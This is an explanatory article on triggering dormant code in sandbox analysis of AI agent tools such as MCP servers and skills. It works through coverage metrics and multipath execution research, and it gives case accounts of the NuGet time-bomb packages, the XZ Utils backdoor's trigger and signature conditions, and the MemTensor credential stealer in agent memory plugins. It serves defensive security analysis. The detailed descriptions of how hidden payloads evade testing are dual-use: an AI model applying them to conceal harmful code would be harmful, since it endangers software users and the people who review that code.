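# Triggering Dormant Code Paths in the Dynamic Analysis of AI Agent Tools

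## What a dormant code path is and why one test run can miss it

Dynamic analysis means running a program, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no lasting harm), and recording what it does. The record covers only the instructions that ran. A dormant code path is a sequence of instructions that does not run under ordinary test conditions, perhaps because it requires a particular date, an unusual input or some earlier event. Security researchers have worked on triggering these paths since the 2000s, mostly in malware and phone apps. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that act on files, networks and online services by calling programs that other people wrote.

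### How an agent calls a tool

An agent tool is a function or program that a language model can call to act on something outside itself. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call works. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. An ordinary deterministic program, the interpreter, reads the request and makes the call, so the model never runs the tool directly. The interpreter then adds the tool's output to the conversation and runs the model again. This loop may repeat several times before the user gets a reply.

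Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, running either on the user's machine or remotely. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example in which the agent's application requests a server's list of tools and receives a calculator and a weather lookup, each with a name, a plain English description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The application then calls the weather tool with the location "San Francisco" and receives a line of text with the temperature, wind and humidity, but the exchange does not expose the code that produced this text.

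A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for an agent to follow. Under the Agent Skills standard, the agent at first loads only the skill's name and description. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions and runs bundled scripts or opens further files as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model opens only when it has a form to fill. Someone who tests that skill on a PDF without a form may never see those instructions used, so even the written part of a skill can be dormant.

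### Why someone would run the tool first

The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But asking the user about every call works badly. Adam and colleagues note that it leads to alert fatigue and assumes that a user who sees a shell command understands what it will do. Asking only about the calls that can do damage is more workable, but someone has to know which calls those are.

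An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and some applications use the label to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt. These labels help only a little because they are hints that nobody enforces. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), a tool from an untrusted server may be labeled read-only and still delete files.

Descriptions have the same weakness, often without any bad intent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code and found 1,907 that did not match. On 400 pairs that people had labelled by hand, 96% of the mismatches the model reported were real. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, which are changes a tool makes outside its returned answer, such as deleting a file or sending data,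 without its description mentioning them. Their example is a weather tool that also saves the queried city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A developer might add these features for ordinary reasons and forget to mention them.

The evaluator runs the tool in a sandbox and records which files it touches, which processes it starts and which machines it tries to contact. The system in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) records the tool's output and exit status, the protocol messages, and any blocked file access or denied connection. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a container that tracks whether the server process is alive, which network ports it opens and what requests it sends.

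Unlike a test run, static analysis (examining a program without executing it) can consider every possible run, but it has to be cautious. If a tool writes to whatever path it receives, the analyst must assume that it could write anywhere, and Adam and colleagues show that a policy built on this assumption alone rejects legitimate calls. Running the tool in a sandbox shows where it actually writes, but only for the calls someone made.

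### Branches and what triggers them

A branch is a point where a program tests a condition and continues one way or the other. A path is one route through those choices. A dormant path's trigger condition is what must be true of the inputs, the time, the environment or the history for that path to run. A logic bomb is harmful code deliberately hidden behind a trigger condition, and both insiders and outside attackers have planted them. Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2022) note in *TriggerZoo* that a logic bomb is often a simple "if" statement with an unusual condition, and that it is hard to tell from a legitimate check.

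Sorting triggers by what they depend on makes it easier to see why an ordinary test would miss them.

The most familiar dormant code paths depend on the date or time. *Demystifying security and compatibility issues in Android Apps* (2023) includes time among its top categories, along with incoming text messages and the phone's location. A test run in March will miss code that runs only on the last day of December.

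Other code paths run only when an argument has a certain kind of value. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested MCP servers by planting dummy credential files and checking whether a tool could return their contents. Of 150 confirmed flaws, 144 could be triggered with a plain file path, while the other six needed the path inside a valid document of the kind the tool expected, such as a Word file. A tool that rejects a malformed document stops before it tries to access the file, so a test with the wrong kind of input never reaches that code.

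The environment covers everything about the machine that the caller does not pass in, including the operating system, the hardware and the privileges of the process. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, lists production host names and administrator rights among the conditions that a 60-second sandbox run did not meet.

Some effects depend on earlier calls. In the Git server that Anthropic published for MCP, Huang and colleagues found that one tool could stage a file from outside the repository (copy it into Git's list of pending changes) without disclosing anything in its response, and a second tool would then return the file's contents. Someone who tried each tool once, in a fresh repository, would have seen no leak. A later version fixes the flaw, but it is normal for useful tools to depend on earlier calls. A shopping cart, for example, has to be filled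 before checkout. Web services have the same property, and *WuppieFuzz* (Rooijakkers, Nijsten and colleagues, 2025) lists bugs that appear only after a sequence of requests among the main difficulties in testing them.

Finally, behaviour can depend on content fetched from elsewhere. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, describes a case in which activating a skill once causes every later agent session to fetch and run code that an attacker controls, even if the user never invokes the skill again. Analysis of the package itself can miss this code, because it may not be in the package at the time of the test.

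These groups overlap. A program that stores something in one session and acts on it in the next depends on both history and time. A condition may also combine several facts, as in an example from Samhi and colleagues that checks the country of the phone network and then the number of cameras.

### Most dormant code is innocent

Programs contain a lot of code that rarely runs. Error handlers run only after an error, users choose some options only once a year, and an annual job is dormant the rest of the year. A conditional check in front of a sensitive operation is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

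*Demystifying Hidden Sensitive Operations in Android apps* (2022) presents *HiSenDroid*, a tool that looks for sensitive operations that run only if some condition on the phone's system or surroundings holds. It found 45,342 of them in 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign apps. On manual review, the researchers identified 43,141 conventional usages, such as checking the Android version before choosing a function, checking that a file exists before reading it, or checking whether the user has granted a permission. The great majority of the guarded operations were therefore routine, even though half of the apps were malware.

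Code written without malicious intent can still do serious harm. For example, a backup tool might reasonably delete its oldest archives when the disk is nearly full, but a test on an empty disk will not trigger the deletion. For the person deciding which calls need approval, the author's motive matters less than the tool's ability to delete archives.

### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share or count of a program's lines, branches or edges that tests have executed. The following harmless function splits the price of sending a parcel among several people and has three branches.

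```python
def price_each(weight, express, member, people):
    total = 5
    if weight > 10:
        total = total + 4
    if express:
        total = total * 2
    if member:
        total = total - 6
    return total / people
```

Line coverage counts the lines that have run. One test with a heavy express parcel, sent by a member and shared by two people, runs all eight lines of the body. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each condition, and this test covers three out of six because every condition was true. Edge coverage counts jumps from one block of code to the next, including the unconditional jump from the end of an indented line to the following "if". A second test, with a light standard parcel from a non-member paying alone, covers the remaining outcomes and jumps.

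| Tests run | Lines | Branch outcomes | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 8 |

Three of the four coverage measures are now full, and both tests gave sensible prices (6 each, and 5). But a member who sends a light parcel by standard post gets a price of minus 1. This is the only one of the eight paths that goes wrong, and neither test took it or five of the others. Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, so twenty branches give 1,048,576. Testers therefore rarely aim to cover every path and settle for covering lines, branches or edges.

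A line that has already run can behave differently on other values. The last line of the function ran without trouble in both tests, but it stops with a division error if "people" is zero. No branch guards it, so a coverage figure would not show that anything was left to test. The Git flaw was similar. According to Huang and colleagues, the tool passed its list of files straight to a library without checking that they were inside the repository. A test with a harmless file would have run the same line that staged somebody's private key when given a different path.

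### Ways of reaching dormant code

The published approaches differ in what they change between one run and the next.

- Coverage-guided fuzzing changes the input, by running many mutated inputs and keeping those that reach new code as the basis for more.
- Symbolic execution also aims at the input, but runs the program on unknowns in place of values and collects the conditions that each path imposes, so that a solver can look for values that satisfy them.
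- Concolic execution collects the same conditions alongside a run on real values.
- A language model can write test inputs from a tool's description or code.
- Multipath execution changes the saved state, usually by returning the program to a snapshot taken at a branch and sending it down the other side.
- Forced execution changes the outcome of the branch itself, without finding an input that would produce it.
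- Testers can also change the surroundings, for example the clock, the files on the machine or the answers that come back from the network.

### Seen and not yet seen

If a sandbox log shows that a tool deleted a file in response to a real input, then the tool can delete files, even if later runs show no deletions. A log without a deletion shows only that none was recorded under the conditions tried. Rooijakkers and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can say anything about the correctness of code that the tests did not reach, and that even full coverage does not mean the testing was exhaustive.

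An effect may be missing from the log because the code never ran, or because it ran and the recorder didn't capture the effect. *MCP-SandboxScan* logs the host and port of denied connections only if a network monitor or policy is switched on. Otherwise its network evidence is limited to attempts that appear in the other material it captures. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their tests, which can miss a violation that needs a precondition their set-up does not reproduce, or one whose effect never appears in the tool's response.

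The person who sets the approval rules can justifiably require a prompt before a call after one recorded deletion, if they care about deletion (deciding which effects count as a problem is a separate difficulty). A clean log alone doesn't justify removing the prompt, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends on which inputs, dates, machines and sequences of calls the runs included.

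## Recorded cases of harmful code that waited for a trigger

Harmful software can produce a clean sandbox log. In three recent incidents, people distributed working software containing harmful code that ran only under a certain condition: a date, a secret key, or a routine event in an AI agent's operation. Only the last involved software made for agents. But developers usually build agent tools on other people's libraries, so a tool's author could have installed any of the three without knowing it was harmful.

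### A date: the NuGet packages

NuGet is the main package registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that someone published there in 2023 and 2024 under the alias shanhai666. Pandya works at Socket, a company that scans open-source packages for malicious code. Most of the packages helped programs query databases, and they did this properly. The harmful part took up about 20 lines among thousands of lines of working code. The same account also published three harmless packages.

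The harmful code ran on every database query and compared the computer's clock with a fixed date. Once that date had passed, it drew a random number and killed the application about one time in five. The date was 8 August 2027 in one package for SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in another for SQL Server and in those for PostgreSQL and SQLite. Pandya points out that the crashes would look like random bugs, and that by then many of the developers who had installed the packages would have moved to other projects or companies.

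A short sandbox run in 2025 would have shown only correct query results. Sending more queries would not have helped, because the random draw happened only after the date check had succeeded. A coverage report would have listed a few lines that never ran, but any library of that size has many such lines.

With the clock set past the later date, a short run would probably have been enough to expose the code, despite the random draw. If each query has a 20% chance of ending the program, the chance that it is still running after *n* queries is 0.8 to the power *n*, which is about 11% for ten queries and 1% for twenty.

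In one package, Sharp7Extend, the random crashes instead began immediately and were due to stop on 6 June 2028. The package is for programs that communicate with Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery. Its name imitates Sharp7, a legitimate library that it includes in full. A second mechanism started 30 to 90 minutes after the program did. From then on, about 80% of the program's writes to the controller failed but were reported to the program as successful. Pandya warns that this could leave safety systems disengaged.

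A ten-minute test of Sharp7Extend would probably have produced a crash, which a tester might have blamed on a bad connection, but no failed writes. Even a two-hour test could have missed the failed writes if the sandbox recorded only files, processes and network connections, because a failed write left a value unchanged on a separate machine, the controller. To detect the failure, the tester would have had to read that value back.

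Socket appears to have found the packages by examining their code. A screenshot in the report shows the company's AI scanner flagging Sharp7Extend for containing malicious code and for having a name that imitates another package's. Most of the packages had the trigger date written directly into the code, so an analyst could read it there years before a test run would have reached it.

Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025. NuGet confirmed that it was investigating, but when the report came out the next day, the packages were still available and had been downloaded 9,488 times. According to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, they are no longer in the registry. Their removal does not protect applications that already include them, and the first of the database dates has not yet arrived.

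The known harm is small. Pandya names no company that suffered a crash, but warns that factories using Sharp7Extend may already have had failures and mistaken them for communication problems. The download figure is a poor measure of the damage because it doesn't show how many working systems include the code.

### A secret key: the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is data compression software that many Linux distributions include. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported that two XZ Utils releases, 5.6.0 in late February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March, contained malicious code. The code was a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in the compression library, liblzma, that targeted the OpenSSH server, which lets people log in to a machine remotely.

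OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. Freund (2024) explained this connection in the message that disclosed the backdoor, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests that the attackers probably chose XZ Utils for this reason.

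The XZ Utils attackers prepared for more than two years. *Closing the Chain* (2025) dates the start to October 2021, when they began working their way into the project by contributing patches. Under the name Jia Tan, they later made themselves the project's primary contact at OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

Several conditions had to hold before anyone could use the backdoor, and the first applied when someone built the library from source. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. The step that started unpacking them was in the release archives but not in the public repository. The build script added the backdoor only for one type of processor and certain compiler tools, and only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, the two common Linux package formats. A developer who built the library from the repository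 would therefore have tested a copy without the backdoor.

Each time a program loaded the finished library, the code also checked that it was running inside the SSH server and that its environment resembled that of a normal system service. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools. If these checks passed, it redirected a function the server calls to verify signatures during a login, so that the attacker's code ran first.

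The remaining condition was a digital signature made with the attacker's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check such a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, describes how the attacker would hide a command inside the key that a client presents when it connects. The backdoor decrypted the command and ran it only if the signature was valid. The signature also covered the server's fingerprint, so a researcher who recorded a command could not replay it against another machine.

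A valid command let the attacker log in with any password or run any program on the server, while a login without one went ahead as usual. In *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, Patrakov (2024) passed on an early analysis by cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network. The same obstacle applies to test inputs in general. Researchers have built fuzzers that search for backdoors, but a mutated input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and a solver cannot feasibly compute one.

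Freund saw the XZ Utils backdoor become active only in the SSH server, so testing XZ Utils alone by compressing and unpacking a file would probably have shown nothing. A test of the server would have shown that logins still worked but took longer. When Freund timed a login attempt for a nonexistent user, the server took about 0.8 seconds to refuse it with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it.

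Even an ordinary login ran some of the attacker's code. Freund's trace of such a login shows the server calling the attacker's function, which then called the normal authentication code. A tester who measured function coverage would have marked the attacker's function as tested, even though the part that carried out commands had never run.

Freund, a software developer and not a security researcher, found the backdoor while investigating slow SSH logins on Debian's development version. The logins were taking a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting problems. The attackers had noticed the Valgrind errors too and tried to fix them in version 5.6.1.

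To find the cause, Freund recorded which branches the processor took with the backdoor active and with it inactive, and looked for where the two runs diverged. The delay came from setup code that searched memory for the functions it needed. This code ran every time the server started with the backdoor active, whether or not the attacker ever connected. Freund discovered the backdoor without triggering it, and at the time of the disclosure had not yet worked out what the injected code was checking for. Others later determined this by reverse engineering the code.

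On the day of the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory, *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024). CISA told users to return to an earlier version, such as 5.4.6, and to search their systems for malicious activity. Few distributions had adopted the affected versions by then, and Freund noted that they had mostly done so in pre-release editions.

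The Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC) found no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor on that government's networks, according to its *Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library* (2024). Neither advisory names a victim. This is reassuring, but less than it would be for most attacks, because Securelist found that the backdoor could suppress the server's log entries about the attacker's connections and replace messages about successful logins with messages about failed ones.

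### An agent event: the MemTensor packages

MemOS is an open-source framework that gives language models and AI agents memory. On 23 September 2026, Socket warned in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) that attackers had compromised two MemOS packages. One was a plugin on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and the other was MemoryOS on PyPI, the main Python registry.

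The plugin connects an agent program called OpenClaw to a memory service. It fetches relevant memories before the agent processes a prompt and stores new ones after the agent finishes. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) compiles findings from four security companies. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin, and version 2.0.34 of MemoryOS, included a hidden program called sckit. It searched for passwords, access tokens and keys to cloud services, code repositories and package registries, and sent what it found to an outside server.

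StepSecurity, one of the four companies, found that the plugin started sckit when the agent's gateway (the long-running process that connects the agent to its users) started, and again whenever the plugin handled a memory recall. On a recall, the plugin also gave sckit the user's prompt. The Python package started sckit as soon as a program imported the package's main module.

Neither package ran the harmful code during installation. Many malicious packages do, and some scanners check that stage. Antipov (2026) notes in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that npm's option to ignore install scripts would not have blocked sckit, and that someone who checked only those scripts could have missed it.

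The results of a short sandbox run would have depended on how far the tester went. If the tester only installed the plugin, the log would have shown a normal installation. Starting an OpenClaw agent with the plugin loaded would also have started sckit, without any special input. For the Python package, importing the module would have been enough, and almost any test of a Python library begins with an import. These trigger conditions were much easier to meet than a date in 2028 or a secret key, and most users would have met them the first time they used the software.

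The tester would still have had to recognise the signs of the problem, which were an extra program and a connection to a server unrelated to the memory service. An outgoing connection alone would not have looked suspicious, because a plugin for an online memory service is expected to contact a server and handle the user's prompts.

Versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 of the plugin were clean, so a user could have tested one of them thoroughly, found nothing, and then received sckit with the next update. (Skills whose linked content changes after a review present a similar problem.) The malicious versions were also the newest when the attack was discovered, so the standard installation command could fetch them without the user choosing a version.

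Antipov credits the security company Aikido with the discovery but does not say what first drew its attention. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, reports that the malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, and Socket published its own warning at 09:16, less than four hours after the last of them. According to SafeDep, another of the four companies, the attackers had changed MemTensor's automated release process to give them the tokens needed to publish new versions. 林 traces the changes to a maintainer's GitHub account, but how the attackers gained access to it remained unconfirmed.

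PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS by the time The Hacker News published its article that day, but the malicious npm versions were still available. By 28 September, those versions were gone and PyPI again offered 2.0.33 as the latest version. The quarantine supports the finding that the Python package was harmful, but does not confirm when the code ran. The press accounts of the timing all depend on the security companies' reports, so their agreement adds little evidence.

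The program could also spread, because it contained commands for publishing infected versions of other packages with stolen tokens and a template for adding itself to other projects' automated workflows. Five days after the attack, Antipov reported that the confirmed damage was limited to the two MemTensor packages and that Aikido had found no public repository where sckit had installed its template. Antipov does not say how many machines ran sckit or how many credentials it stole.

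Huntress' later report, *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays*, describes a worm on hundreds of computers. The worm may be related, but the shared name is not enough to show that it is the same program.

### How the cases came to light

Nobody is known to have found any of the three by triggering the harmful code in a routine sandbox test. Socket's scanner flagged code in a NuGet package. Running the software did help reveal the XZ backdoor, because the backdoor's preparations had the side effect of causing a half-second delay that puzzled a developer.

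The time to discovery varied widely. The NuGet packages were public for at least ten months and perhaps more than two years, the first backdoored version of XZ Utils for about a month, and the MemTensor packages for a few hours. Three cases are too few to show whether the type of trigger explains the difference, because they also differ in how widely people used the software and who was watching it.

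The three incidents are also a biased sample, since an incident is recorded only when somebody notices it. Valsorda, in the analysis that Patrakov passed on, thought the XZ backdoor "got caught by chance" and wondered how long it would have taken otherwise. A similar backdoor that caused no delay might still be undiscovered. The incidents show that such harmful code reaches public registries and Linux distributions, but they cannot be used to estimate how much of it is there now.

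## Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007): rewinding a program to take the other branch

A tester who suspects that a program checks the date can move the sandbox clock forward, but has to guess how far. Guessing is harder when the trigger is a file name or a command from a remote server. In *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) avoided guessing by working out the condition from the program as it ran. Their system, built at the Technical University of Vienna to analyse Windows malware, is an early example of multipath execution, which explores both sides of a branch. In *RAMBO*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2016) credit it as the first use of the idea on malware that reacts to its environment.

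Moser and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative of running each sample on many differently configured machines, because it could take hundreds of runs per sample and most of the configuration changes would not affect the program. Some triggers, such as a file left by an earlier attack, would also be nearly impossible to set up by chance.

### From a label to the other branch

The researchers extended their group's existing sandbox, which ran Windows 2000 inside Qemu, a program that imitates a whole PC. Every instruction passed through Qemu, so they could follow individual values through memory. The analysis has four steps.

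1. When the program reads the clock, a file or the network, the system attaches a label to the data, with a separate label for each byte. It also labels the answer when the program asks whether something exists, such as a file, an internet connection or an entry in the registry (the Windows settings database).
2. As the program copies and processes the data, the system tracks the labels in a "shadow memory", which records the label of every byte of real memory. Security researchers call this taint tracking.
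3. When a labelled value decides a branch, the system saves a snapshot. The snapshot contains the program's memory, the processor's registers, the labels and the conditions collected so far. The program then continues in the direction that its actual input sends it, and the system records what must be true of the input for it to go that way.
4. When the program tries to exit, the system intercepts the call and restores the latest snapshot. It looks for a value that would reverse the branch, writes it into memory and lets the program continue down the other side.

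The last step repeats until no snapshot has an unexplored branch. The program also returns to a snapshot if it crashes or spends 20 seconds on one path. The researchers needed the time limit because some malware loops endlessly.

### Three runs of a small program

The paper's first example is a program with two tests, shown here in Python.

```python
x = read_input()
if x > 0:
    if x < 2:
        print("ok")
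exit()
```

Suppose the input is 2. The system saves a snapshot at the first test, and the program continues because 2 is greater than 0. The system saves another at the second test. Since 2 is not less than 2, the program skips the print statement and tries to exit.

The system now returns to the second test and looks for a value of x less than 2. The program reaches this test only if x is greater than 0, so the only whole number that fits is 1. The system changes x to 1, and the program prints "ok" and again tries to exit.

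That leaves the first test. For the third run, x has to be 0 or less. The conditions from the second test no longer apply because the program has not reached it yet. The system picks 0, and the program goes straight to the exit, where the system now lets it stop.

| Run | Starts at | Conditions on x | Value used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beginning | x > 0 and x ≥ 2 | 2 | Exits |
| 2 | Second test | x > 0 and x < 2 | 1 | Prints "ok", exits |
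| 3 | First test | x ≤ 0 | 0 | Exits |

The recorded conditions prevent the system from following infeasible paths, which no real input could cause. Without them, it might have chosen −5 for the second run. That is less than 2, but a program that really received −5 would never have reached the second test. The analyst can also use the conditions to see what triggers the behaviour, in this case an input of 1.

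### Why every copy has to change

Real programs often copy their input several times before testing it. In another of the paper's examples, a program reads the number 0 and passes a copy to a function, which exits unless the copy equals 5,384. If it does, the program prints the original number. Changing only the copy would get the program past the check, but it would then print 0, which is impossible in a real run.

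To prevent this, the system supplements the shadow memory, which maps memory addresses to labels, with an inverse mapping from each label to all the addresses that currently hold it. When the system rewrites a value, it uses the inverse mapping to find every copy and change them all together.

Values that the program has calculated from the input should change too, but not to the same number as the input. The system therefore gives each calculated value a new label and stores an equation that links the new label to the old one. If the program adds 10 to a value with label *l*₀, the result gets label *l*₁ and the system stores *l*₁ = *l*₀ + 10.

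The paper shows how far this can go with a routine that turns text into a number. The input is the text "00", and the program later tests whether the resulting number is 82. Computers store each digit as a character code, which is 48 for "0", 49 for "1" and so on. If the two codes are *c*₀ and *c*₁, the system has to solve

10(*c*₀ − 48) + (*c*₁ − 48) = 82

where both codes must stand for digits. The solution is 56 and 50, the codes for "8" and "2". The system writes these into the original text, and updates the number and the intermediate results to match.

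All of these relations are linear, meaning that they only add or subtract labelled values or multiply them by constants. The system could solve only linear equations and inequalities, so it could not reverse operations on individual bits or table lookups that use the input as the position. If the value it needed to change was connected to one of these operations, it did not explore the other branch.

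It also skipped a branch when the equations had no solution. This indicates that no input could lead the program down that branch after the branches it had already taken, whereas an unsupported operation leaves it unknown whether such an input exists.

### Results on 308 malware samples

The researchers tested 308 malware samples from 92 families, all supplied by an anti-virus company. Of these, 229 read at least one of the labelled inputs. The most common were the clock and the network, each read by 134 samples. In 172 samples, the labelled data decided at least one branch, so the system could look for further behaviour.

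To see how much more code ran, the researchers counted basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions without a branch in the middle. They compared the total with that of an ordinary single run.

| Additional code, relative to one run | Samples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 21 |
| 10% to 50% | 71 |
| 50% to 200% | 37 |
| Over 200% | 43 |

Moser and colleagues conclude that almost half of malware has significant hidden functionality. They seem to be counting the 151 of 308 samples (49%) whose code coverage rose by more than 10%. But the extra code isn't necessarily harmful. Several samples checked whether another copy of themselves was already running, and the other branch only made them quit. The researchers also didn't test any harmless programs, which would probably have shown plenty of extra code too, judging by *HiSenDroid*'s results on Android apps.

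However, the system had only 100 seconds for each sample. It finished 58% of the samples and left unexplored paths in the other 42%, so a longer analysis would probably have found more. The coverage percentages compare the result with the first run, not with the whole program, so they don't show how much code remained unexplored. Moser's doctoral dissertation, *Analyzing Malicious Code and Infrastructure* (2009), reports the same samples and figures, so it does not count as a second test.

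The individual cases are more convincing than the totals. The Blaster worm flooded a server with traffic only if the day was later than the 15th and the month was August or later. A run on 1 January would have shown no attack. The system changed the day and then the month, and reported both the attack and the dates that trigger it. Blaster read the date as text and converted it to numbers, so the analysis had to reverse the kind of conversion described above.

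The Kriz virus looked for a file called KRIZED.TT6. If the file was missing, the virus copied itself into the Windows system folder and stopped, so an ordinary sandbox would have recorded only an installation. The harmful behaviour appeared when the file already existed.

The largest increase, 3,414%, came from the Plexus.B worm, which ran its main code only if its own file name contained "upu.exe". The copy in the laboratory had a different name, so the ordinary sandbox missed nearly everything.

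The system could also recover the commands that a bot (malware that takes orders from a remote server) would accept. It kept the bot from contacting anyone and supplied labelled random characters when the bot tried to read from the network. The bot compared these characters with its list of commands, and each comparison was a branch that the system could reverse to reveal the command and the action that followed. Comparing two words letter by letter would have created a snapshot for every letter, so the researchers added a shortcut that explored only two outcomes, one where the whole words matched and one where they didn't.

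### Path explosion

Saving or restoring a snapshot took 4 milliseconds on average, and a snapshot took up about 3.5 megabytes. Even on a 2007 computer, the main obstacle was the number of paths rather than the time or space that snapshots needed. That number can double with every branch, as in the parcel-price function, a problem researchers call path explosion. In general, *n* independent conditions produce up to 2 to the power *n* paths (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025, *Symbolic Execution in Practice*).

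If every path ran to the 20-second limit, the analysis would get through five paths in the 100 seconds allowed for each sample. Ten independent branches give 1,024 paths, which would take almost six hours. Thirty branches give more than a billion paths, which would take about 680 years to run one after another.

Most programs have fewer feasible paths than the formula allows. The small program above has two tests but only three paths, because it reaches the second test only after passing the first. Loops increase the number of paths. According to *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), the widely used analysis program KLEE treats each additional trip around a loop as a new path. If the input determines the number of trips, there may be no practical upper limit. An analyst can cap the number of trips, but Bailey and Nicholas warn that this may miss bugs that appear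 only after more of them.

Path explosion is still a problem in analyzing software packages. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Python malware that checks three times whether it is running on Windows, macOS or another system. Three checks with three outcomes each make 27 paths, but only three are possible because the operating system stays the same. An analysis that kept its values consistent could discard the other 24.

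PyFEX does not require consistency, so it limits the number of paths by merging them when they rejoin after a check. On a collection of malicious Python packages, the researchers estimated that an analysis without merging would start an average of 955 processes per package, whereas PyFEX started 44. The estimate is conservative because it excludes 73 packages that would each have needed more than 100,000 processes. But merging requires choosing between conflicting values from different paths, so what the surviving process does next may not match any real run.

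### Squeeze: a tree of network connections

Another way to limit the number of paths is to choose in advance which kind of trigger to look for. Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and Platzer (2011), in *Detecting Malware's Failover C&C Strategies with SQUEEZE*, focused on bots with backup servers. A bot usually contacts a backup only if its main server is unavailable, so the code for doing this stays dormant while the main server works.

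Their system, Squeeze, saves a snapshot whenever a sample tries to contact a new address. It either allows or blocks the connection, and can return later to try the other option. It needs no equations because it changes the network rather than the values in the program's memory. But every new address doubles the number of possible paths, and the researchers considered it impractical to explore them all. Malware that scans the internet for victims may try a practically unlimited number of addresses.

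Blocking everything would not have worked either, because some samples must first download the actual bot, and others check that they are online by contacting a popular website and stop if it doesn't answer. The researchers therefore used what they already knew about command servers to choose a route through the tree.

Strategy A allowed all connections until the bot contacted a known command server. It blocked that server and then each new address the bot tried, but went back and allowed an address if the bot stopped communicating. Strategy B allowed each connection until its traffic matched one of 192 known command patterns, then returned to the snapshot and blocked that connection.

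Both strategies follow one branch deep and ignore most of the others. This worked well on Koobface, a bot with many servers. Squeeze blocked the servers one after another, which led the bot to contact up to fifty of them within the six minutes allowed per sample. A complete tree with fifty such decisions would have more than a quadrillion paths.

The researchers tested 4,013 samples with strategy A and 4,333 with strategy B, all of which had contacted command servers in an ordinary sandbox. Only 54% and 58% triggered Squeeze's blocking, partly because several days had passed and some servers had disappeared. Most of these samples then showed no further network activity. Squeeze found confirmed new command servers for 9% of samples with strategy A and 8% with strategy B. This added 201 servers to the first list and 185 to the second, increases of 12.6% and 19.7%.

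When a sample went silent, the researchers could not tell from the log whether it had no backup or was waiting for something else. For the Zbot family, they could confirm from the toolkit's source code, which had become public, that the bot relied on a single main server for its configuration. Samples of the Pakes family had backups but waited several minutes before trying each one. Squeeze shortened these waits by moving the sample's clock forward. In one case it skipped more than half an hour and found 20 additional addresses that a six-minute run at normal speed would have missed.

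Neugschwandtner and colleagues point out that the 2007 method suffers from path explosion, and that Squeeze has a much smaller tree to explore. The tree is smaller because Squeeze assumes in advance what the trigger is, so it would not look for Blaster's date check or the file that Kriz needed.

### What the 2007 system could not reach

Restoring a snapshot rewinds the program but not the server it is connected to. If the program sends a message, is rewound and sends it again, the server receives it twice and may close the connection. Moser and colleagues therefore cut off the network and supplied random data instead. Their solver could turn that data into a command word, but it could not supply a second program the malware was supposed to download.

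The same problem affects the sandboxes that developers now build for AI agents. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier state and try something else. The system can keep local files and processes separate between attempts, but it can keep remote data separate only if the remote service supports this. Without that support, rewinding a tool that has just placed an order does not cancel the order.

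The 2007 snapshots also covered only one process, not the whole machine, so the researchers had to stop programs from closing files that a later path might need. The system did not repeat signals (short notifications from the operating system) after a rewind, and could not guarantee that a program's threads would run in the same order. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues instead saved the entire system, which was slower but kept everything consistent.

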